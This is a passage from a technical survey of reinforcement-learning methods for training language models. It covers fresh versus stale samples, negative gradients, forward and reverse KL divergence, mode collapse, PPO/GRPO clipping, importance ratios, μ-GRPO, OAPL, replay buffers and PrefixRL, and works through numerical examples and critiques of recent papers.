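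FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy) adjusts both balances during training. From the recent success rate $\hat p$ and entropy $\hat H$, it computes

$$\alpha = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{3(1-\hat p)}{2\hat p},\, 1,\, 3\right), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(1 + \hat H - H^*,\, 0.3,\, 1\big)$$

The method multiplies every advantage by $(1-p)^{\alpha - 1}$ and divides the advantages of failures by $\delta$. Early in training $\alpha$ is 3, which favours hard problems, and it falls to 1 as the success rate rises from one third to 60 per cent. Successes and failures have equal weight until entropy drops below the target $H^*$, which Decugis and colleagues set at half the initial entropy. After that, failures count up to 3.3 times as much as successes.

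FADE reached its highest pass@1 earlier than the best fixed weighting did, by 20,000 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 2,000 steps with the larger one. Entropy collapsed when $\delta$ was not adjusted, and the model lost diversity when $\alpha$ was not adjusted. But setting the target too high brought back the one-directional updates of failure-heavy training.

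## Do fresh samples and negative gradients help for the same reason?

On-policy sampling draws training responses from the current model, while a negative gradient lowers the probability of certain responses during training. Tajwar and colleagues tested whether using both helps more than using either alone, and then proposed a single explanation for why each helps.

### Combining the two choices

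To combine fresh samples with negative gradients, the researchers ran DPO and IPO on pairs sampled from the current policy. The table shows each method's final results. The bandit column uses IPO and the reward function whose best responses were unlikely at the start. The other columns use DPO and give response lengths, where shorter is better. The reported spread is in brackets.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
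|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO or DPO | no | yes | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| Online RWR | yes | no | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| Online IPO or DPO | yes | yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

Online IPO or DPO came first or tied for first in every column, so Tajwar and colleagues call fresh samples and negative gradients complementary. The benefit of combining them varied. In the bandit problem, online IPO beat both methods that used only one of them. In Min Length, offline DPO reached the same length as online DPO but took about three times as long. In Skew Length, offline DPO had a worse average, but its runs varied so much that fresh samples may have mainly improved reliability. All the methods performed similarly in Mode Length, where good responses were already likely.

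PPO also uses fresh samples and negative gradients, yet it did much worse than online DPO on the two length tasks. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss gets a stronger and less noisy signal from the same batch. They caution that online DPO will not always beat PPO and recommend it only as an option worth trying. In later experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO and GRPO each led on one of the two instruction benchmarks, which supports this caution.

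Published AlpacaFarm results also only partly fit the pattern. Methods such as ReST, which draw fresh samples but never lower the probability of any, beat supervised fine-tuning and lost to methods with both fresh samples and negative gradients. But the top two methods were PPO and offline DPO, and offline DPO draws no fresh samples. A negative gradient can apparently make up for some of the lack of fresh samples, which is one reason to look for a common explanation of why both help.

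### Two directions of the KL divergence

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. Here, it is a response or a group of similar responses with high probability. Training can bring a policy $\pi$ towards a target $\pi^*$ by minimising either of two KL divergences. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi)$, is large if the policy misses responses that are likely under the target, so researchers call it mode-covering. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, is large if the policy often produces responses that are unlikely under the target. It can stay low even when the policy misses some good responses, so it is called mode-seeking.

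Tajwar and colleagues argue that fresh samples and negative gradients both make training mode-seeking. For RL on fresh samples, maximising the KL-regularised objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence, because the objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, as shown earlier.

They extend the claim to online RWR and similar methods by assuming that these share RL's objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, instead interpret RAFT as minimising a forward KL divergence, because it trains by maximum likelihood on filtered samples. The two readings apply at different time scales. Within one round, training minimises the forward KL divergence to a reweighted copy of the policy that generated the samples. If the trainer makes only one update before sampling again, that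 update is also, up to a constant factor, a REINFORCE step with the weight as its reward. The forward-KL reading becomes more accurate with more updates per round.

Offline supervised methods minimise a forward divergence. If each response from the reference policy has a non-negative weight $F(x,y)$, the average loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[F(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = Z_F\, \mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \text{constant}, \qquad \tilde\pi = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, F}{Z_F}$$

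where $Z_F$ makes the probabilities of $\tilde\pi$ add up to one. The target $\tilde\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ only if the weights are $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in RWR. Best-of-4 in the running example has a target that gives C a probability of 0.34, whereas $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 0.25$ gives it 0.86. A weak result from offline best-of-N may therefore come from its modest target as much as from the direction of the divergence.

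The argument is weakest for offline DPO and IPO, which do not minimise the reverse divergence. Here Tajwar and colleagues compare one update with and without its negative term. If that term has a coefficient of size $c$, it widens the log-probability gap between the two responses by an extra

$$\eta\, c\, \big(\|g_l\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are again the gradients for the preferred and dispreferred responses. Averaged over every dispreferred response the policy could produce, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. At least one choice of dispreferred response must therefore widen the gap or leave it as it was. This proves that a suitable dataset exists, which is much weaker than showing that a typical dataset is suitable. The preferred response itself is certain to gain only under a further condition, that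 the two gradients do not point in similar directions on average. Likelihood displacement occurs when that condition fails badly enough.

They also argue that the squeezing effect concentrates probability on the current policy's most likely response, which may be wrong. Minimising the reverse divergence moves the policy toward a mode of the target, while an isolated negative gradient strengthens whichever response the policy already makes most likely.

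### One step under each divergence

The difference between the divergences is easiest to see with separate logits. Let $p$ be the current distribution and $q$ the target. One gradient step changes the logit of response $y$ by

$$\text{forward:}\quad \eta\,\big(q(y) - p(y)\big)$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \eta\, p(y)\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

Suppose the policy again gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but B and C are now both good responses and the target is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). The reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \| q)$ is about 0.80. With a step size of 1, the two methods proceed as follows:

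| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Forward KL, first change to logits | −0.50 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Reverse KL, first change to logits | −0.59 | +0.36 | +0.23 |
| Forward KL, probability after three steps | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Reverse KL, probability after three steps | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The forward step raises C most because C is furthest below its target. The reverse step raises B more than C, even though they have equal targets, because it multiplies each change by the response's current probability. After three reverse steps, B has overshot its target while C is less than halfway to its own. But the good responses have a combined probability of 0.78, against 0.74 under the forward divergence. Tajwar and colleagues call this pattern mode-seeking, meaning that training quickly moves probability to some good responses but not others.

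If training continues, however, both methods reach (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), since either divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. GX-Chen and colleagues show this with a target that has two peaks. When they fitted a single bell curve, minimizing the reverse divergence placed it on one peak, while minimizing the forward divergence spread it across both. A flexible distribution reproduced both peaks under either divergence. The usual contrast between mode-seeking and mode-covering thus depends on the model being too simple to represent its target. Tajwar and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to how the model changes during training, which matters because training usually stops before convergence.

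### Does the explanation fit the experiments?

The factor $p(y)$ makes the reverse step small for unlikely responses. Suppose there are only two responses, and the good one has a current probability of 0.001 and a target of 0.9. A forward step raises its logit by about 0.9, and a reverse step by only 0.009. By this formula, mode-seeking training should be slowest when good responses are rare, but Tajwar and colleagues found fresh samples most useful in that case.

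Their theorem about faster reallocation under the reverse divergence avoids this difficulty by restricting the probabilities to suitable ranges. Take two responses with the same current probability $p$ and different targets $q_1 > q_2$. Comparing the two formulas shows that the reverse step separates them more only if

$$p > \frac{q_1 - q_2}{\log(q_1/q_2)}$$

The right-hand side always lies between the two targets. The reverse divergence therefore lowers the probability of overly common responses quickly but raises the probability of overly rare ones slowly.

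The forward formula also assumes that the trainer can sample from the target. An offline trainer has only a fixed dataset, which contains few good responses if it was drawn from a reference policy that rarely gives them. The multi-round search in the best-of-4 example therefore fits the experiments better than the one-step comparison does.

With right-or-wrong rewards, both divergences give a first step in the same direction. When training starts from the reference policy and aims at $\pi^*$, the reverse step reduces to $\eta\, p(y)(r(y) - \bar r)/\beta$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If A has reward 0 and B and C each have reward 1, both divergences change the logits in the ratio −4 : +3 : +1, for any $\beta$. The first steps differ only in size, but later steps also differ in direction.

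### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues locate the loss of variety in the target instead of the path. Dividing the formula for $\pi^*$ at one response by the same formula at another gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

With a small $\beta$, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and differ in reward by 0.1, then $\beta = 0.001$ makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy, so lowering $\beta$ does not make the rarer one more likely relative to the other.

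The target of (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) therefore requires different rewards for B and C. With $\beta \approx 0.455$, it is the optimum if the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1.5. If the rewards for B and C are both 1, the optimum is about (0.14, 0.64, 0.21), and B is still three times as likely as C.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), supplies the missing reward. It takes the good response $z$ that is most likely under the reference policy as an anchor and gives every good response $y$ the reward

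$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

In the example, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1 to 1.5, which makes their target probabilities equal.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, the model gave both answers about equally often in many runs.

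The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of diversity to the objective, "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". The ordinary runs do not fully support this. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it should not eliminate an answer that the starting model gave reasonably often, and no run should settle on the less likely answer. The path of training and chance in sampling must also have contributed.

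*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the learning dynamics of expected reward cause the collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. In the running example, when B and C both earn 1, a step on expected reward alone raises B's logit by 0.18 and C's by 0.06, so B becomes even more likely relative to C although it is no better. Without a KL penalty, any mixture of B and C is optimal, and nothing restores the balance later. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

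Changing the penalty to a forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi)$, doesn't solve the problem, because a mode-covering penalty need not make training mode-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target changes but still preserves the reference model's probability ratio between equally rewarded responses. The gradient of the penalized objective also doesn't match that of a forward divergence to any fixed target.

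### Does RL narrow the range of answers?

A model can lose variety among its correct answers, or lose the ability to find any correct answer to some problems. GX-Chen and colleagues' theory explains only the first loss. With right-or-wrong rewards, the KL-regularised optimum raises the success probability on any problem the reference policy can sometimes solve, so pass@k should rise for every $k$.

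There is good evidence of the first kind of loss. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared the correct answers of a Qwen-2.5-Instruct model before and after GRPO. The answers became less varied on all three measures and all six mathematics benchmarks. On one measure, variety fell by between 8 per cent on OlympiadBench and 35 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

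Results are less consistent on open-ended tasks. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, GRPO lowered the variety of meanings from 0.220 to 0.193 but raised the variety of word sequences from 0.413 to 0.497. The number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed.

The debate about the second kind began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compared base models with versions trained by RL with a verifier, across several model families and algorithms. It reported that the base models could already produce all the reasoning paths of the trained versions, and that training reduced the range of problems the models could solve when given many attempts at each.

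*What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossover in a small test of Qwen3-14B. After 200 steps of RL, pass@1 had risen by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, a fall of that size would amount to a single problem, so this result adds little evidence.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to limited sampling. If so, the loss should occur mainly on problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts but would probably solve at least once in a few hundred. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.01, 92 per cent of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer. When a group contains none, GRPO makes no reward update on that problem, but updates on other problems change the shared parameters and can make the correct answer even less likely.

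Zhou tested a safeguard that draws eight responses from the base model before training on each problem. If none is correct, it replaces the GRPO objective with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Across three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO. The result shows that the losses are avoidable and fits the proposed cause, although the penalty could also prevent drift that has other causes on these problems.

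Training for too long makes the loss worse. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The derivative of pass@k with respect to a problem's success probability $p$ explains why further training had so little to offer:

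$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1 - (1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$, this is almost zero once the model succeeds in one of eight attempts. Updates on such a problem can no longer raise its pass@256, but they still concentrate the policy and can affect other problems.

A falling average can also hide gains. Yuan and colleagues found that the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can extend what a model can solve if a curriculum addresses the lack of successful samples on the hardest problems.

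In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled responses were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop grew with the success rate. The updates on all-wrong problems could only make the sampled responses less likely. Zhu and colleagues' training on failures alone also preserved pass@k at large $k$.

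Both results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 explanation that negative gradients help by making training mode-seeking. On fresh samples, pushing down failures can keep a policy broad, while reinforcing successes narrows it. The explanation fits better when training on a fixed dataset pushes down responses the policy already rarely gives, because squeezing then concentrates the policy.

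## How far can samples be reused?

To save time, most RL runs generate responses in bulk and train on them as the policy changes. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* points out that even standard GRPO typically makes four updates per round of sampling, so three of every four updates use stale samples, generated by an earlier version of the policy. How much further samples can be reused depends partly on how they became stale.

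### Four sources of staleness

| Source | What happens | Age of the samples | Same response used again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several minibatches per round | the trainer splits one round of samples and updates on each part in turn | up to 3 updates with four minibatches | no |
| Repeated passes | the trainer goes over the same batch $T$ times | up to $T - 1$ updates if the batch is one minibatch | yes |
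| Parallel generation | the generator keeps sampling with old weights while the trainer updates | from 1 update to over 1,000 | not necessarily |
| Numerical differences | the two programs compute different probabilities from the same weights | present even at age zero | no |

Only repeated passes are sample reuse by definition, although papers often use "reuse" for any training on old samples.

In parallel generation, also called asynchronous training, generation and training run at the same time. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an early study of this approach, found that online DPO tolerated old samples best among the methods tested, and that larger policies tolerated them better than smaller ones.

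The numerical differences arise because developers generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with other software, so sampling more often cannot remove them. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which sudden growth in these differences contributed to the collapse of GRPO runs.

### Importance ratios

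Old samples arrive in the wrong proportions. If the old policy gave C a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.2, C turns up half as often in the old data as it should. Weighting each sample by its importance ratio corrects this for any quantity $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)} f(y)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)]$$

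The correction is exact on average but can be very noisy, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that most token ratios are within about 5 per cent of 1. Over 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the response's ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so response ratios of 5 or 1/5 are common. A few heavily weighted responses dominate each batch, and 1,000 old responses carry about as much information as 80 fresh ones. At 10,000 tokens, a normal length for reasoning models, the weighted average is useless.

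PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token with its own ratio $\rho_t$ alone. This keeps the noise down but no longer gives the true gradient, since it ignores how likely the current policy is to reach that point in the text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, bound the error for a response with advantage $A$ by

$$|A|\,(e^{D} - 1) \sum_t \|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\|, \qquad D = \sum_t |\log \rho_t|$$

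If the average $|\log \rho_t|$ is 0.01, the factor $e^D - 1$ is 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 22,000 for 1,000 tokens. The actual error is usually far smaller than this bound, because $D$ sums absolute values while ratios above and below 1 partly cancel in the product. The bound is useful for understanding why long responses are riskier, but not for estimating the size of the error.

### How clipping stops an update

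Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Let $\rho$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO takes the minimum of $\rho A$ and the same expression with $\rho$ limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, which corresponds to new probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6.

With an advantage of +1, training raises the token's probability. At 0.55, $\rho = 1.1$, both terms are 1.1, and the token's coefficient is 1.1. At 0.65, the terms are 1.3 and 1.2. Their minimum is the constant 1.2, so the gradient is zero.

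With an advantage of −1, training lowers the token's probability. Once it reaches 0.35, $\rho = 0.7$, so the unclipped term is −0.7 and the clipped term is −0.8. The minimum is the clipped term, which is again constant, so its gradient is zero.

| Advantage | Current probability | $\rho$ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| +1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
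| −1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | −1.3 |

The third and last rows show tokens whose probabilities other updates have moved in the wrong direction. Clipping does not affect these tokens, so that training can reverse the change, and it sets no upper limit on the coefficient in the last row.

Clipping can stop the loss from pushing the policy further from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, but the clipped loss has no term that pulls the policy back. Ritter and colleagues note that every ratio is 1 on the first update, so nothing is clipped and one large step can carry the policy far from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. Clipped tokens also contribute no gradient, so anything the policy could still have learned from them is lost.

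Li and colleagues try to reduce the correction instead of cutting it off. For each token they compute $M$, the largest ratio of current to old probability for any token in the vocabulary at that position. They accept the sampled token with probability $\rho_t / M$, where $\rho_t$ is its own ratio. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep $\rho_t$. In practice they compute $M$ over only the old policy's most likely tokens, which adds about 1 per cent to training time. If the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratios are 0.83, 1 and 2. $M$ is then 2, and the test accepts the three tokens with probabilities 0.42, 0.5 and 1. The accepted tokens occur in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as under the current policy.

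The paper concludes from this that the method leaves the gradient estimate unchanged. But the estimate also includes the rejected tokens, and in the example the total is wrong. The test always accepts the third token, so it counts with its old share of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The method adds some bias but lowers variance, as clipping does. Li and colleagues report gains on mathematics and search tasks with Qwen3 models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, so the trade-off may well be worthwhile.

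### The reuse experiments of 2024

In the Min Length task, Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO performed about as well with $T = 8$ updates on each sample as with $T = 1$. For the same number of samples, Best-of-N improved when $T$ rose from 1 to 2 but got worse when $T$ was much larger. In the bandit problem, online RWR generally learned more slowly as $T$ grew, although it did better with $T = 5$ than with $T = 2$, and with $T = 10$ than with $T = 7$.

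They attribute the contrast to PPO's clipping, which removes samples that the policy has moved too far from. Best-of-N has no such mechanism, and repeated training on old winners pulls the policy towards the older policy that produced them, so it explores less. In the earlier best-of-4 example, only a new round of sampling can raise the ceiling, however many passes the trainer makes over the existing samples.

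This explanation doesn't account for why stale minibatches slowed PPO down in the same task, even though PPO clips those too. One possible reason is that clipping depends on how far a token's own probability has moved. On a second pass, the tokens that the first pass moved most have reached the edge of the range, so clipping drops them from the update. The tokens in a stale minibatch have not yet had their own update, so most of them keep their full weight even when the policy has changed in other ways.

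### A thousand updates on one round of samples

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* tested much staler samples, making 1,024 updates per round of sampling. With the usual clipping range, GRPO lost 4 to 9 points of average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, depending on the model, because clipping removed more and more tokens as the policy changed. Widening the range to 0–5 restored fast early learning, but the run later collapsed.

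The researchers traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages in which some token had become extremely unlikely, with a ratio below about $10^{-4}$. Removing the other tokens that came after these unlikely tokens from the update helped, but removing only the unlikely tokens did not, since their tiny ratios already made their gradients small. Suppose an unlikely token has a ratio of 0.0001 and a later token has a ratio of 0.9. The later token's weight should also include the ratios of the tokens before it, which would make it about 0.00009, but GRPO gives it a weight of 0.9, ten thousand times too much.

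The proposed method, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide range but drops a below-average response entirely if any of its tokens falls under the threshold. The table compares average accuracy after 4,096 updates in every run.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per round | GRPO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
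| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks, so the differences of less than a point between the outer columns mean little, but the recovery from the middle column is much larger. μ-GRPO also worked with parallel generation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.7 using μ-GRPO with a lag of up to 1,024 updates, compared with 47.9 using ordinary GRPO with a lag of at most 4.

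Two further tests separate the benefit of extra updates from the harm of using older samples. In the first, the researchers sampled only once, drawing eight responses to each training prompt, and changed only the batch size.

| Prompts per batch | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,259 | 44.2 |
| 64 | 629 | 43.8 |
| 128 | 314 | 42.6 |
| 256 | 157 | 41.9 |

In each row, batch size times the number of updates is about 40,000, so the trainer used each response about once. The experiment therefore tests stale minibatches, and with the same old samples, more small updates worked better than fewer large ones. It does not test how many times a trainer can reuse a sample.

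The second test fixed the number of updates at 4,096 and varied the number of sampling rounds. Even with the collapse under control, average accuracy was lowest with one round, at 45.7. It was 46.1 with two rounds, 48.0 with four and 47.3 with eight.

### Regression instead of ratios

Ritter and colleagues drop importance weights and clipping altogether. Their method, called OAPL, uses the KL-regularised objective from the first section but measures drift from the policy that generated the samples. The formula for the optimum then gives

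$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V(x), \qquad V(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

The trainer estimates $V$ from a group of old responses and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. The equation holds for each response separately, so the samples can come in any proportions.

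In the running example with $\beta = 0.5$, $V$ is about 0.25. The loss is lowest when C is 4.5 times as likely as before and A and B have fallen to 61 per cent of their old probabilities. This puts A, B and C at 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45, the optimum found earlier. The loss stops pushing A down once it reaches its target and pushes it back up if it falls further, as in IPO. The loss also sets targets for the probabilities themselves, not just their ratios, so if A, B and C all reach their targets, no probability is left for the garbled response D that an offline DPO policy could drift towards.

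The first test of OAPL used competition mathematics and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. OAPL copied its weights to the generator every 50 updates, while GRPO used samples at most one update old and an importance correction for the software mismatch. Over three runs, OAPL scored higher on all three benchmarks at pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10, and avoided the entropy collapse seen with GRPO. The result shows that good performance does not require fresh samples, but leaves open how GRPO would perform with a lag of 50. The GRPO run also had no counterpart to OAPL's penalty for drifting from the generating policy.

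The programming test was more extreme. Starting from a 14-billion-parameter model, Ritter and colleagues generated eight responses per prompt, discarded prompts without a correct response, and trained for about 400 updates before sampling again. They then trained for four passes on a new dataset for 4,000 prompts, so this stage did reuse samples. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other developers had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. It used about 200,000 samples, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder.

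This comparison is less controlled than the mathematical one because discarding unsolved prompts also saved samples, the researchers reported the best of four checkpoints, and they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

### Replay buffers

A replay buffer stores old responses so that the trainer can mix them with new ones. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) kept all fresh responses in each step and added half as many old ones. It deleted responses more than 10 steps old and sampled from the rest with probability proportional to $\sqrt{|A|}$, where $A$ is the response's advantage. In a group with one correct and seven wrong responses, the correct one is about 2.6 times as likely to be replayed as each wrong one.

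Across three runs per model, replay raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.6 points for the Qwen3-Base models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and by 1.7 points for the 4-billion model, though this last gain was smaller than the spread between runs. The 4-billion model's chance of at least one correct answer in 8 or 16 attempts rose more clearly, from 42.0 to 48.9 per cent. Part of the advantage came from extra training, since each step with replay processed more tokens. When Yoo and colleagues compared runs at equal numbers of trained tokens, on the four contest benchmarks and with four attempts per problem, replay raised accuracy by only 0.75 points and the chance of at least one correct answer by 2.5 points.

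With the 4-billion-parameter model, a simpler form of replay, which drew whole groups at random from a common pool of fresh and old responses, scored 26.9 per cent, lower than the 27.8 for GRPO without replay. In single runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, limiting the age of replayed responses to 10 steps gave 16.6 per cent and limiting it to 60 gave 15.3, compared with 15.8 for GRPO without replay.

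At that limit, fewer than 1 per cent of the replayed tokens had ratios outside the clipping range, so clipping offered almost no protection. Small deviations can still add up over a long response. The stored advantages also become stale. If the policy once solved a problem in one of eight attempts but now finds it easy, the old correct response still has an advantage of 2.65, which was calculated from the earlier success rate.

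In *Buffer Matters*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used batches that combine fresh responses to problems with mixed results, new responses to problems the model had earlier failed, and replayed responses from the last three steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 56.0 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, against 51.6 for GRPO, with only 8 per cent more generated responses. RePO, which mixes replayed and fresh samples, reached 50.5.

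The gain is not mainly evidence for reuse, because the method also trains on new responses to hard problems, which come from the current policy. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the full method scored 60.3 and GRPO scored 49.4. The method scored 47.8 without the hard problems and 51.6 without the old responses. On geometry problems, removing either component left the method below GRPO. Old responses fill places in the batch that filtering leaves empty, so some of their benefit may come from batch size alone.

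### Reusing the beginning of a correct response

When a problem is so hard that GRPO samples only wrong responses, earlier computation may still have produced a rare correct one. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found that supervised fine-tuning on such responses made the model's entropy collapse, and that importance-weighted RL on them was unstable.

PrefixRL adds the first part of a correct response to the prompt and lets the current policy write the rest. The trainer updates only on the new tokens, so it needs no importance ratio. Suppose a solution depends on an idea that the policy has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding, after which it succeeds half the time. A group of eight responses then has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing a success. If the prefix already includes the idea, the chance is over 99 per cent.

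The policy must still learn to find the idea without the prefix, so the trainer mixes in the original problems. But Setlur and colleagues found that training on prefixed problems alone also improved performance on the originals, which they call back-generalization. This effect depends on shared parameters, so it could not happen in the toy model with separate logits. The policy also did more than copy the prefix, and sometimes learned a better strategy than the one the prefix contained.

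On hard problems, PrefixRL reached a given training reward twice as fast as supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses followed by RL, even counting the compute used to find those responses. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 points higher. Prefixes from a Qwen model also helped a policy based on Llama. Adding prefixed problems provably leaves the best policy unchanged if some optimal policy in the model class reproduces the correct responses with certainty.

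### Why the results differ

| Test | Held fixed | Age of old samples | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, batch size | samples | up to 1,259 updates | wide clipping, dropped responses |
| *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, sampling frequency | updates | up to 4,096 updates | the same |
| Ritter and colleagues, programming | neither | about 400 updates | regression |
| Yoo and colleagues, main test | fresh samples per step | up to 10 steps | clipping, age limit |
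| Setlur and colleagues | total computation | any | none needed |

When the number of samples is fixed, an extra update on old data only has to be better than no update, because it requires no generation. When the number of updates is fixed, each update on old data replaces one on newer data. The same method can therefore benefit from 1,259 updates on one dataset and still do better with four rounds of sampling than with one.

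Sample ages measured in updates are also hard to compare across studies, because learning rates and batch sizes affect how far each update moves the policy. This may be why an age of 60 steps hurt in one study and 1,024 updates did not in another. μ-GRPO also trains on whole groups of responses from a single old policy, whereas Yoo and colleagues mix single responses from many policies and favour those with large advantages. The advantages of these replayed responses therefore don't average to zero, as those in a full group would.

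Starting models differ in how many usable samples they produce. In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, 34 per cent of the groups generated by the 0.6-billion-parameter model contained both right and wrong responses, compared with 49 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain from replay. Larger models do not reliably tolerate stale samples better, although *Asynchronous RLHF* found that they did. With 1,024 updates per round and ordinary clipping, Qwen3-Base lost 4.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 9.1 points at 8 billion.

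The 2026 tests all used tasks with checkable answers. Earlier results from Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that longer lags may be safer on such tasks than with a learned reward model.

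## Why can negative gradients on old samples make training collapse?

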